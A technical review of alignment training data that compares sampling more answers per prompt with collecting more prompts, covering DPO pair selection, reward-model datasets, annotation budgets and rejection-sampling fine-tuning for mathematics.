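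A pool of 400 is probably larger than necessary. The best result in the table above, 50.7, used a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean, which is the average maximum of about 27 draws from a normal distribution. Changing the loss can also matter more than enlarging the pool. Meng and colleagues reported 53.7 for SimPO with five samples per prompt, higher than any DPO result in the study.

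The study does not test using the extra samples on new prompts. With roughly 60,000 prompts, five answers each make 300,000 answers and 400 each make 24 million, enough to give five answers to each of 4.8 million prompts. Training on the pairs from all 4.8 million prompts would take 80 times as many gradient steps, so the larger pool has an advantage for a developer who must limit training compute or who has no more prompts. For other developers, the experiment does not show whether more samples per prompt or more prompts would be better.

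*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao et al.), a later study by the same first author, took the chosen answer from 20 samples, but only for the hardest prompts, where five might be too few. The Tülu 3 model reached length-controlled win rates of 33.6 and 33.2 in two versions of the experiment, compared with 34.4 with five samples for every prompt. Taking the hardest prompts' chosen answers from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave 34.4 in one version and 26.1 in the other, so better chosen answers alone did not make the hard prompts more useful.

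### Choosing a better pair from the same pool

The highest and lowest answers in a pool differ in quality, but they also differ in length, tone, layout and much else that a developer may not want to teach. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score for pairs that takes both kinds of difference into account:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

Here r is the difference between the two reward scores, e is the number of token edits that turn one answer into the other, and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A high DCRM means a large difference in reward for a small difference in wording and probability. Across the datasets tested, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled win rate from training, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone.

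Huang and Goyal then used the score to choose pairs from existing pools of five answers per prompt. On LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, the average reward gap was 15% smaller and the edit distance 18% smaller than with best-against-worst pairs. The length-controlled win rate nevertheless rose from 22.8 to 24.8, with no new prompts or answers. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat the gain was negligible (22.36 to 22.41), probably because that model's answers are so similar that the choice of pair makes little difference. The reward gap is still essential, since choosing the most similar pair regardless of reward gave a win rate of only 14.8.

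They also enlarged the pool for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat from five answers to eight, using the same prompts. This required generating 60% more answers and raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.4% to 23.4% and the raw rate from 17.2% to 17.9%. They suspect the gain is small because a single model wrote all the answers, which limits how much the answers can differ. They think any method that keeps sampling from one model will reach the same limit. The result covers only one model and one small increase in pool size, but it is consistent with how slowly the expected best score grows. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best of five is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of eight is 1.42.

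### Training on many candidates at once

With K = 32, a method that trains on one pair leaves 30 answers unused. Several losses use more of them. The oldest approach uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the pairwise model behind DPO to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best answer from all K, then the next best from the remaining K − 1, and so on. Computing the loss requires the policy's probability for every answer, which takes memory and compute in every training step.

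Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, compared training methods using 100 answers per prompt on two datasets about helpful and harmless behaviour. Training on full rankings took 168 GPU hours, training on pairs took 63, and their own method took 64. Their method uses the best answer as the chosen one and draws one rejected answer at random. Late in training, the draw favours rejected answers with high scores, which are hard to tell from the best.

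Rankings used more compute with no visible benefit. With DPO's log-ratios on the first dataset, a separate reward model gave the trained models' answers average scores of 0.430 for rankings, 0.431 for pairs and 0.430 for HPS. A language model judge rated HPS's answers better than those from pairs in 59% of comparisons and worse in 14%, with ties in the rest. But when Zou and colleagues varied K between 5, 20, 50 and 100 for HPS, the reward scores and the similarity to reference answers stayed about level. Only the gap between the policy's log-ratios for chosen and rejected answers grew, which measures how strongly the policy separates the two answers rather than the quality of the answers it generates.

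Another option is to divide the answers into a chosen set and a rejected set. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, whose method first appeared under the name SWEPO, use this loss for each prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\sum_{y\in Y^{+}}e^{\beta h(y)}}{\sum_{y\in Y^{+}\cup Y^{-}}e^{\beta h(y)}}$$

Y⁺ is the set of chosen answers, Y⁻ is the set of rejected answers, and h is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The loss equals the DPO loss when each set contains one answer. When there are more answers, training shifts probability from the rejected set as a whole to the chosen set as a whole. A weighted version gives more influence to answers whose scores are far from the prompt's average.

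The cleanest test of this loss uses the answers that come with UltraFeedback, so every method has the same prompts and candidate pool. On a Mistral base model, the length-controlled win rate was 16.6% for DPO, 18.4% for the set loss and 20.3% for its weighted version. On a Llama base model, the rates were 16.9%, 18.4% and 20.1%. Setting one chosen answer against all the others gave only 15.2% on Mistral, below DPO, so using more answers is not enough by itself to raise the win rate.

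The results on instruction-tuned models look more impressive but are harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and used the top two and bottom two. With this method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.0, against 40.3 with DPO. But they took the DPO figure from Meng and colleagues, who ranked answers with the small model PairRM, whereas Gupta and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, ordinary DPO reached 48.2. Most of the apparent gain may therefore come from better scoring.

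Gupta and colleagues also report steady improvement on this model as the number of answers per prompt rises from 2 to 8. The prompts stayed the same, so K = 8 took four times as much generation as K = 2. In a further experiment on Mistral, training with the set loss on 25% of the prompts did better than DPO on 50%. They conclude that many answers per prompt are worth more than many prompts at a constant budget. The budgets match in the number of training answers, since one run used four answers to each of a quarter of the prompts and the other used two answers to each of half. But the loss changed along with K and n, and without a run that applies the set loss to fewer answers and more prompts, the loss could explain the improvement. The set loss also did better than DPO at every checkpoint when both had the same training time, but that experiment again compares the two losses, not two values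 of K.

Theory does not settle the question either. Gupta and colleagues prove that a certain bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, but their result, like the V_answer term in the sampling variance, does not cover error from the choice of prompts. Zou and colleagues derive upper bounds on the distance from the ideal policy. These bounds grow with K, in proportion to K/√n for HPS and K²/√n for full rankings. If the bounds were tight, going from 5 answers to 100 would require 400 times as many prompts to keep the HPS error constant. But quality hardly changed with K in Zou and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the bounds are far from tight.

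### Selecting a few rejected answers from a large pool

In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) combine a large pool with a small training set. They sample 32 answers per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, keep the best as the only chosen answer, and select several rejected ones. The simplest version selects the lowest-scoring answers. A second version represents each answer's meaning as a vector, clusters the vectors, and selects the lowest-scoring answer from each cluster. A third selects answers that lie close to as much of the low-scoring part of the pool as possible, on the assumption that making one answer less likely also makes similar answers less likely.

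All the methods compared used the same prompts and the same 32 answers, but training on several rejected answers takes more compute per prompt.

| Method, with 32 answers per prompt | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst (SimPO) | 47.6 | 44.7 | 34.6 |
| Best against several lowest | 50.8 | 50.5 | 35.3 |
| Best against the lowest in each cluster | 52.4 | 52.1 | 39.4 |
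| Best against answers chosen for coverage | 51.6 | 51.2 | 37.9 |

Using several rejected answers improved the length-controlled win rate by about 3 points, and choosing them from different clusters of similar answers added up to 1.6 more. The lowest-scoring answers tended to be near-copies of one another, so using a few of them added little information beyond the first. Larger pools make this problem worse, and choosing from different clusters helps avoid it.

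The 32 samples look less useful when compared with other studies. The best result, 52.4, is below the 53.7 that Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO with five samples per prompt and a different reward model. For SimPO with best-against-worst pairs, the published figures on this model are 53.7 at K = 5, 47.6 at K = 32 and, from *Finding the Sweet Spot*, 44.6 at K = 400. Three groups produced these figures with different settings, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but nothing in these results supports enlarging the pool while keeping that pairing rule.

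### Sampling again after the policy improves

A developer can also spread the answers over several rounds, training after each one and sampling the next batch from the improved policy. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this. Each round can replace both the reference model and the source of the answers, which shifts the policy towards answers it rarely or never produced before. Drawing a larger pool from the original policy can only find the best of the answers that policy already produces.

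In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, Gupta and colleagues divided the UltraFeedback prompts among three rounds and sampled five fresh answers per prompt in each. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 44.6 after the first round, 49.0 after the second and 53.8 after the third. For Mistral-7B-Instruct it was 26.0, 28.2 and 33.4. A single round over all the prompts, also with five answers per prompt, had given 49.0 on Llama and 28.2 on Mistral. The three rounds used no more prompts or answers in total, so the gain of about 5 points on each model probably came from sampling with a newer policy. Every run used five answers per prompt, so the results don't show whether a larger pool would help more in early rounds or in late ones.

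The same figures also give a rough idea of the effect of adding prompts. With the same K, Llama scored 44.6 after one round on part of the prompts and 49.0 after one round on all of them. Training on all the prompts also took more gradient steps, and Gupta and colleagues did not design the two runs as a comparison, but the 4.4-point difference is at least as large as the gain Xiao and colleagues got from raising K from 5 to 400.

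## Prompts against responses under a fixed labelling budget

An experiment that directly compares more answers with more prompts has to cut the number of prompts, n, whenever the number of answers per prompt, K, rises. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) did this while holding constant the total number of answers that would need labelling, and found that more answers to fewer prompts gave better models. Several other experiments seem to contradict this result, but most of them hold a different quantity constant or start from a larger K.

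### 48,000 answers in three arrangements

Song and colleagues started from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which each prompt has two answers and a human choice between them. The language models Curie and Alpaca supplied a third and a fourth answer, and a reward model scored and ranked all the answers. The researchers then built three datasets of 48,000 answers each: 24,000 prompts with two answers, 16,000 with three, and 12,000 with four. They also built a second series one-eighth the size.

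They trained two base models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on the top-ranked answer alone. The other, Preference Ranking Optimization, trains on the full ranking with a weighted form of the Plackett–Luce loss and adds a fine-tuning term for the best answer. A second reward model scored the trained models' answers to test prompts, with these averages:

| Model and training | 24,000 × 2 | 16,000 × 3 | 12,000 × 4 | 3,000 × 2 | 2,000 × 3 | 1,500 × 4 |
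|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, ranking loss | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 | 53.31 | 53.00 | 55.25 |
| LLaMA-7B, best answer only | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 | 53.80 | 53.74 | 55.05 |
| OPT-1.3B, ranking loss | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 | 50.13 | 50.76 | 52.28 |
| OPT-1.3B, best answer only | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 | 50.47 | 51.26 | 51.93 |

Four answers per prompt beat two in every row of the table, at both budgets. As a check, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers from the LLaMA-7B models, with each pair shown in both orders, and the models trained with more answers per prompt again did better.

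Song and colleagues also ran the combinations with unequal budgets, which allow a rough comparison between adding prompts and adding answers. With the ranking loss and two answers per prompt, going from 3,000 prompts to 24,000 (three doublings) raised the score of OPT-1.3B by 3.7 points and that of LLaMA-7B by 1.9. Going from two answers to four on 12,000 prompts raised them by 2.5 and 3.0. Doubling K therefore helped about as much as two doublings of n for the smaller model and nearly five for the larger. They think that a pretrained model already has most of the ability it needs and that a few prompts are enough to bring it out. They also suspect that many of the added prompts were near-duplicates, and propose a measure of prompt diversity that accounts for this.

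The results at the smaller budget are irregular. With both training methods, LLaMA-7B did slightly worse with three answers to each of 2,000 prompts than with two answers to each of 3,000. With three answers and the ranking loss, it scored 54.74 on 1,500 prompts, 53.00 on 2,000 and 56.05 on 3,000. The larger datasets contain the smaller ones, so it is hard to see why adding 500 prompts would lower the score and adding another 1,000 would more than restore it. The drop is more likely due to chance, because limited compute allowed only one training run per setting for LLaMA-7B. Differences of about 2 points between its runs may be noise, and most of its gains from four answers are no larger than that. The gains of 1.5 to 2.4 points for OPT-1.3B are better evidence, because that model had three runs per setting.

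### What else changed along with K

The two-answer datasets contain only answers from HH-RLHF, while half of the answers in the four-answer datasets come from Curie and Alpaca. The number of answers and the variety of their sources therefore increased together. A third and fourth answer from a single model would probably have differed less from the first two and helped less.

The "annotation budget" is simulated, because the reward model ranked all the answers. No person labelled the added ones, and the model re-ranked the original pairs that people had already judged. The reward models used for training and testing both come from the OpenAssistant project and may share some errors. If so, picking the best of four answers is more likely than picking the best of two to select one that both models overrate.

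The datasets are also equal in size only when counted in labelled answers. A labeller who judged every pair would make 24,000 comparisons for the first dataset, 48,000 for the second and 72,000 for the third. This threefold difference doesn't explain the result, though, because four answers to 3,000 prompts make only 18,000 comparisons, yet they gave higher scores than two answers to 24,000 prompts for both models and both training methods. For LLaMA-7B, the scores were 55.35 against 55.16 with the ranking loss and 56.14 against 54.63 with ordinary fine-tuning.

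Every run lasted 4,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. At the same batch size, a run on 3,000 prompts repeats each prompt eight times as often as a run on 24,000. The comparison therefore suits a developer whose number of training steps is fixed. A developer who makes one pass over the data would train for more steps on the larger set of prompts, and might see a different result.

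Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the top-ranked answer, so going from two answers to four can help only by improving that answer. If scores are normally distributed, its average score rises from 0.56 to 1.03 standard deviations above the prompt's mean. With OPT-1.3B at the larger budget, fine-tuning gained 2.4 points from four answers, while the ranking loss gained 1.5. Much of the benefit evidently doesn't require training on comparisons, although Song and colleagues credit the clearer signal that comparisons provide.

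*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly finds, in theory and experiments, that results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answer and comparatively little on the rejected one. This fits the improvement when going from two answers to four, where the main change is a better top answer. But it is too strong as a general rule, because changing only the rejected answer moved the win rate by 7 points when Xiao and colleagues formed pairs from 400 answers per prompt.

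### Beyond four answers

Song and colleagues stopped at K = 4. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, went up to 128 while keeping the number of labels constant. They sampled all the answers from one Mistral-7B model, so adding answers did not also add sources, and trained the same model with DPO on the best and worst answer to each prompt. They again used a reward model in place of human labellers. Like Song and colleagues, they counted a ranking of K answers as K labels, and they used fewer prompts as K rose. This favours large K somewhat, since ranking eight answers is probably more than four times the work of ranking two.

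The figures below are percentage win rates against the model before DPO, averaged over three runs. A second reward model, Eurus, is the judge.

| K, all labelled | Share of the prompts used | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | HH-RLHF, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | 57.1 | 61.5 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| 128 | 1/64 | 52.9 | n/a | n/a |

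Jinnai and Honda present the result at K = 4 as agreeing with Song and colleagues. It does, but the gain is only about 1 point, which on AlpacaFarm is no more than the standard deviation between runs. A slightly more conservative sampling setting at K = 2 gave 57.9 and a higher average reward score than K = 4. With PairRM as the judge, K = 4 was about 1 point worse than K = 2 on helpfulness. Halving the number of prompts to get four answers for each therefore did little harm and may have helped slightly. Since all the answers here came from one model, the larger gain in the earlier study may be partly due to its answers from Curie and Alpaca.

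At higher K, having fewer prompts began to hurt results. Harmlessness dropped by 5 points between K = 4 and K = 8, and at K = 128 the model was barely better than before training. Helpfulness was the exception, with its best equal-budget result at K = 8. Jinnai and Honda suggest, but did not test, that a model can learn to be helpful from a few excellent answers but needs a wide range of examples to learn what to avoid. Each prompt gives one pair, so the run at K = 128 had only a 64th as many pairs to train on as a run at K = 2, and part of its poor result may come from too little training. Song and colleagues avoided that problem by fixing the number of training steps.

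When Jinnai and Honda kept all the AlpacaFarm prompts and labelled all 128 answers to each, the win rate rose to 67.3%. This takes 64 times as many labels, which is practical when a reward model does the scoring but rarely when people do.

### New pairs from the same answers

A developer can also increase the number of training pairs without sampling more answers. The Allen Institute tried this while building Tülu 3, forming additional pairs from UltraFeedback's four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. It compared datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs, the largest of which has nearly all six possible pairs for every prompt. On average, DPO on 383,000 pairs did about as well as DPO on 64,000, and scores on AlpacaEval, the reading test DROP and the mathematics test GSM8K declined slightly.

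In a separate experiment, they increased the number of unique prompts, and DPO results improved noticeably on several benchmarks. They concluded that collecting unique prompts is more worthwhile. Their final preference dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 271,000 pairs.

These two experiments do not compare prompts with answers under an equal budget. Adding unique prompts also added answers, labels and training steps, whereas recombination added only pairs and training steps. K stayed at four throughout. A fair test would have used the budget for the additional prompts to add new answers to the original prompts.

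Recombination also lowers the average quality of the chosen answers. If a dataset has one pair per prompt and the chosen answer is the best of four, that answer averages 1.03 standard deviations above the prompt's mean, assuming normally distributed scores. If the dataset instead uses all six pairs from those four answers, the best answer is the chosen one in three pairs, the second-best in two and the third-best in one, so the average falls to 0.56. This is the same average as for the best of two (K = 2), because any pair taken from the four is in effect a random pair.

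*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar on a tiny scale, for a model that completes sonnets. DPO on 65 pairs from new prompts raised a text-similarity score by 0.28 points over supervised fine-tuning. With 325 pairs from 65 prompts, the best checkpoint was the one before DPO began. The pairs for each prompt differed only slightly in their rejected continuations. Score differences this small could easily be chance.

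*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, in which the same models were trained on five open preference datasets with the same settings. On a Llama model, Tülu 3's dataset raised the average benchmark score by 3.9 points and UltraFeedback raised it by 1.3. On a Qwen model, the gains were 3.0 and 1.8. Both datasets come from four answers per prompt, and Tülu 3's is about four times as large. It also covers more kinds of task and allows more gradient steps per pass, so the number of prompts is only one possible reason for the difference.

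### Rankings and questions for reward models

Developers face the same choice when they collect data for a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The reward model's training data had 33,000 prompts. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

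At first the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. In a ranking of nine, every answer takes part in eight comparisons, so one pass over the comparisons repeats each answer eight times. They then kept all the comparisons for a prompt together and averaged their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}}=-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

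Here r is the reward model's score, and the sum runs over all pairs of answers to prompt x. The model scores each answer once and uses that score in every comparison. This took less compute, stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. The averaging also gives every prompt the same weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that prompts with more answers would otherwise dominate the loss. A prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

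OpenAI did not test whether more prompts with fewer answers each would have been better. But the overfitting shows that 36 comparisons from one ranking are worth far less than 36 from separate prompts. Overfitting may also help explain the Tülu 3 result, since the recombined pairs also repeat the same answers.

Later reward models have also used short rankings. For *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), people ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. Many of the prompts came from datasets with only two answers per prompt, so a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 wrote the third. As in Song and colleagues' data, the added answer came from a new source.

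Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared more prompts with more responses per prompt at equal dataset size, using mathematics problems. In one series they sampled 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each of the 11,000 questions in a training set. In the other they sampled 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. For instance, 5 solutions to each of 11,000 questions and 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions both make 55,000 training examples. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 4 or 64 answers that another model had written to each MATH-500 problem.

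At every size, more questions with fewer solutions gave the better reward model. The gap was wider when the reward model chose among 64 answers than among 4. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. Hou and colleagues recommend collecting varied prompts first, then sampling more answers to each. In their separate experiments on training the policy, however, additional prompts soon stopped helping.

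### Why the experiments disagree

Hou and colleagues used at least 5 solutions per question, while Song and colleagues used at most 4 answers per prompt. Hou and colleagues' experiment therefore provides little evidence about the range in which Song and colleagues found an advantage for more answers. A second, third and fourth answer can help more than additional prompts even if a tenth and a twentieth do not.

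The two experiments also use the answers differently. In the mathematics data, each solution is a separate training example, labelled correct or incorrect. A fortieth solution to a problem adds one more example to the 39 the reward model already has for that problem. This resembles estimating an average, where K = 1 is best if prompts themselves take no compute.

When a developer trains only on the best answer, or on the best and the worst, additional answers also raise the quality of the chosen answer, though by less each time. For normally distributed scores, going from two answers to four raises the expected best by 0.47 standard deviations, and going from four to eight adds another 0.39. At a fixed labelling budget, each doubling also halves the number of prompts. The first halving may do little harm if many prompts are alike, but later ones remove whole kinds of request. In Jinnai and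 Honda's experiments, the loss from fewer prompts began to outweigh the gain from more answers somewhere after K = 4 answers per prompt for general instructions and harmlessness, and no earlier than K = 8 for helpfulness.

Song and colleagues' ranking loss lies between these two cases because it uses every answer but gives the best one a special role. Their results with it can't separate the value of better top answers from the value of more comparisons.

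### Generating many answers and labelling two

So far K has meant both the answers generated and the answers labelled. Jinnai and Honda's own method, Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization (AEPO), separates the two. For each prompt, the model generates up to 128 answers. A small language model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the distance d between two vectors measures how much the answers differ. AEPO then gives every possible pair this score:

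$$S(y_1,y_2)=-\bar d(y_1)-\bar d(y_2)+\lambda\,d(y_1,y_2)$$

The term d̄(y) is the average distance from answer y to the other candidates, so the first two terms favour typical answers. The last term, weighted by λ, favours pairs of answers that differ from each other. With 128 candidates there are 8,128 pairs, few enough to score them all. Only the highest-scoring pair goes to a labeller and is then used for DPO training. The method assumes that similar answers deserve similar rewards, so a judgement on two typical but different answers should reveal the most about the unlabelled ones.

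At two labels per prompt, AEPO with λ = 1 reached a win rate of 60.3% on AlpacaFarm and 71.6% on harmlessness, compared with 57.1% and 68.3% for two random answers. On helpfulness it gained less than a point over random pairs and did worse than labelling eight answers to a quarter of the prompts. With λ = 0, which ignores diversity and picks the two most typical answers, the AlpacaFarm win rate fell to 55.3%, below random choice. Two typical answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so a preference between them carries little information.

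AEPO reduces the number of labels needed by generating more answers, so whether it saves money depends on the prices of both. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for GPT-4o to write an answer to a school mathematics problem. At that price, 126 additional answers would cost $0.29. If a human label costs $0.67, AEPO raises the cost per prompt by a little over 40%, and the same money would pay for labels on about 40% more prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to collect preference data, puts the cost of a human judgement between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair. At $0.10, the additional answers would cost more than the label. A 7-billion-parameter model like the one in Jinnai and Honda's experiments writes answers for much less than GPT-4o, so AEPO probably does save money when people do the labelling. But Jinnai and Honda did not compare it with spending the generation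 budget on more prompts.

In the published version, *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2025), Jinnai and Honda keep the same scoring rule but now treat typical answers as more representative of what the model writes, rather than as better, as in the 2024 paper. They also added two other selection methods as baselines and a dataset of Japanese moral judgements. AEPO did better than the baselines at the same labelling cost. As before, the performance of DPO with all K answers labelled declined once K passed a certain point.

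*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies the same principle to data in the style of UltraFeedback. Many language models answer each prompt, and a selection rule picks the most informative pair of answers for labelling. The two rules it recommends improved results across several prompt sources and training algorithms. Generating all those answers takes a lot of compute, and the paper lists choosing which models to query before they generate anything as a priority for future work.

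### Cheaper labels and better pairs

None of the later studies repeats Song and colleagues' comparison using human rankings and answers from a single model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, increases its reward-model data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 by adding prompts, while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. It samples 600 answers to each prompt and uses each answer in only one pair, which avoids the repetition that troubled OpenAI. But since K never changes, the experiment measures the effect of adding prompts and does not show how many more answers per prompt would have the same effect.

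The larger change since 2024 is that labels have become less of a constraint. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used no labels. They took the 271,000 prompts of Tülu 3's preference data and had two small Qwen models answer each one. They always treated the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer as rejected. This ordering is wrong for some prompts but right on average. After DPO on these pairs, Tülu 3's starting model matched the finished Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. The original recipe had used four answers per prompt from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels.

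Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts, halved K and removed the labelling cost without losing performance. They found that the chosen answer only has to be roughly as good as what the starting model writes. Above that level, the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters most. This seems to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which claims that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. Experiments that vary K cannot show which matters more, because a larger K changes both the chosen answer's quality and the gap.

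In a smaller test, Geng and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers as the chosen responses and a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the larger model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same chosen answers lowered it to 62.7. Fine-tuning on single answers therefore depends more on a large K, which supplies answers better than the model's average. For preference pairs, two well-chosen sources can provide much of the same benefit at K = 2.

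Label quality also limits the benefit of adding prompts. Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model to check the pairs in the five datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's, its preference matched the recorded one only 70–80% of the time. They left out noisy and redundant pairs to build a mixture from all five datasets that was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's and gave better results on key benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a similar pattern for reward models. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs steadily improved performance. People had fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the curated pairs.

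## Rejection sampling: how many samples to draw and how many to keep

In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the number of answers drawn per prompt (K) can differ greatly from the number kept for training. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, drew 100 answers to each question from a 7-billion-parameter model. An average of 53 per question were correct, but the training set kept only about five solutions per question, including the original human one. Generating all 100 answers takes compute, but only the solutions kept for training add gradient steps.

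### Keeping the best answer or every correct one

A reward-model filter keeps only the highest-scoring of the K answers to each prompt, so each prompt contributes one example regardless of K. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) works this way.

Tasks with a known answer allow a correctness filter. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, write the set of surviving answers to prompt x as

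$$Y^{+}(x)=\{\,y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_K\}:\mathrm{corr}(y)=1\,\}$$

where corr(y) is 1 if the final answer is right. This set can contain anything from none to all of the K answers. A developer who keeps all of it gets many examples from some prompts and none from others.

Many of the surviving answers are near-copies, so Yuan and colleagues kept only one solution for each distinct list of equations. When they left the duplicates in, accuracy was similar, and three of the four models did slightly worse despite much longer training. The number of distinct solutions is therefore a better measure of the data's value than the number of correct ones.

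### The chance of a usable answer

If the model solves a prompt with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one correct answer in K tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

For a hard prompt with p = 0.05, the chance of drawing at least one acceptable sample is 0.19 at K = 4, 0.56 at K = 16 and 0.96 at K = 64. With K = 4, a developer would lose about four-fifths of such prompts.

A larger K makes more of the developer's existing prompts usable, but if new prompts are free, spreading the same number of samples over more prompts yields more usable ones. The table shows the results of dividing a fixed budget of 12,000 sampled answers among prompts with p = 0.05.

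| K | Prompts tried | Prompts with a correct answer | Correct answers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 600 | 600 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 556 | 600 |
| 16 | 750 | 420 | 600 |
| 64 | 188 | 181 | 600 |

Every row has the same expected number of correct answers, but at K = 64 those answers come from fewer than a third as many prompts as at K = 1. Drawing many answers makes sense when hard prompts are scarce, as they are in mathematics.

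### Why easy prompts take over

If each draw on a prompt is correct with probability p, K draws yield pK correct answers on average. At K = 16, a prompt with p = 0.9 yields 14.4 correct answers and one with p = 0.05 yields 0.8, a ratio of 18 to 1. At K = 64 they yield 57.6 and 3.2, so a larger K doesn't reduce the imbalance if the developer keeps every correct answer. It does if the developer keeps at most one per prompt, because the expected numbers kept are then 1.00 and 0.56 at K = 16, and 1.00 and 0.96 at K = 64.

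Prompts vary widely in difficulty. Deng and colleagues sampled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the DeepMath problems and found that it solved about 40% of them almost every time and about 18% almost never. Drawing more samples for the easy problems mostly adds more correct answers, and a correctness filter removes nearly all the samples for the hard ones.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the resulting bias in MetaMathQA, a popular dataset of machine-written solutions. It looked at the part that adds new answers to the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels. Level 5, the hardest, has the most problems, but 51.1% of them had no new correct answer, and only 10.5% of the answers were to Level 5 problems.

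Tong and colleagues tried two remedies. Their Uniform rule keeps sampling until each prompt has 40 correct answers. Their Prop2Diff rule makes the number of correct answers proportional to the prompt's failure rate, with 192 for the hardest prompts and at least one for every prompt. They compared both with ordinary rejection sampling on the same GSM8K and MATH prompts, using about 590,000 training examples in each case. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL wrote all the answers. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks:

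| Model trained | Ordinary rejection sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The gains were mainly on hard problems. With Prop2Diff, Llama-3-8B rose from 39.7% to 46.6% on MATH but fell from 81.7% to 81.1% on the easier GSM8K. The two stronger models gained only about a point on average.

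Tong and colleagues added one correct answer for every hard prompt that ordinary sampling had missed, but results on MATH hardly improved. In small datasets, however, guaranteeing one answer for each easy prompt raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points.

### What it takes to reach the hard prompts

The comparison in *DART-Math* holds the number of kept answers fixed, but not the number drawn. If each draw is correct with probability p, getting 40 correct answers takes 40/p draws on average, which is 44 for p = 0.9, 800 for p = 0.05 and 40,000 for p = 0.001. Tong and colleagues therefore limited the draws per prompt. A limit of 2,048 let more than 90% of prompts reach their target under the Uniform rule, for about 5 million draws in total. Prop2Diff needed a limit of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million draws to do the same. To get above 95%, they drew about 150 million answers, which took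 160 days of computing on one A100 processor. They suggest that having only 85% or 90% of prompts reach their target might work nearly as well with much less compute.

Very hard prompts also lower the quality of the kept solutions, because a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a problem by sound reasoning once in 1,000 tries, and by a lucky mistake equally often. Half of the kept solutions will then be faulty. If it solves another problem soundly half the time and still makes a lucky mistake once in 1,000 tries, only about one kept solution in 500 will be faulty. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their filter does not check the reasoning.

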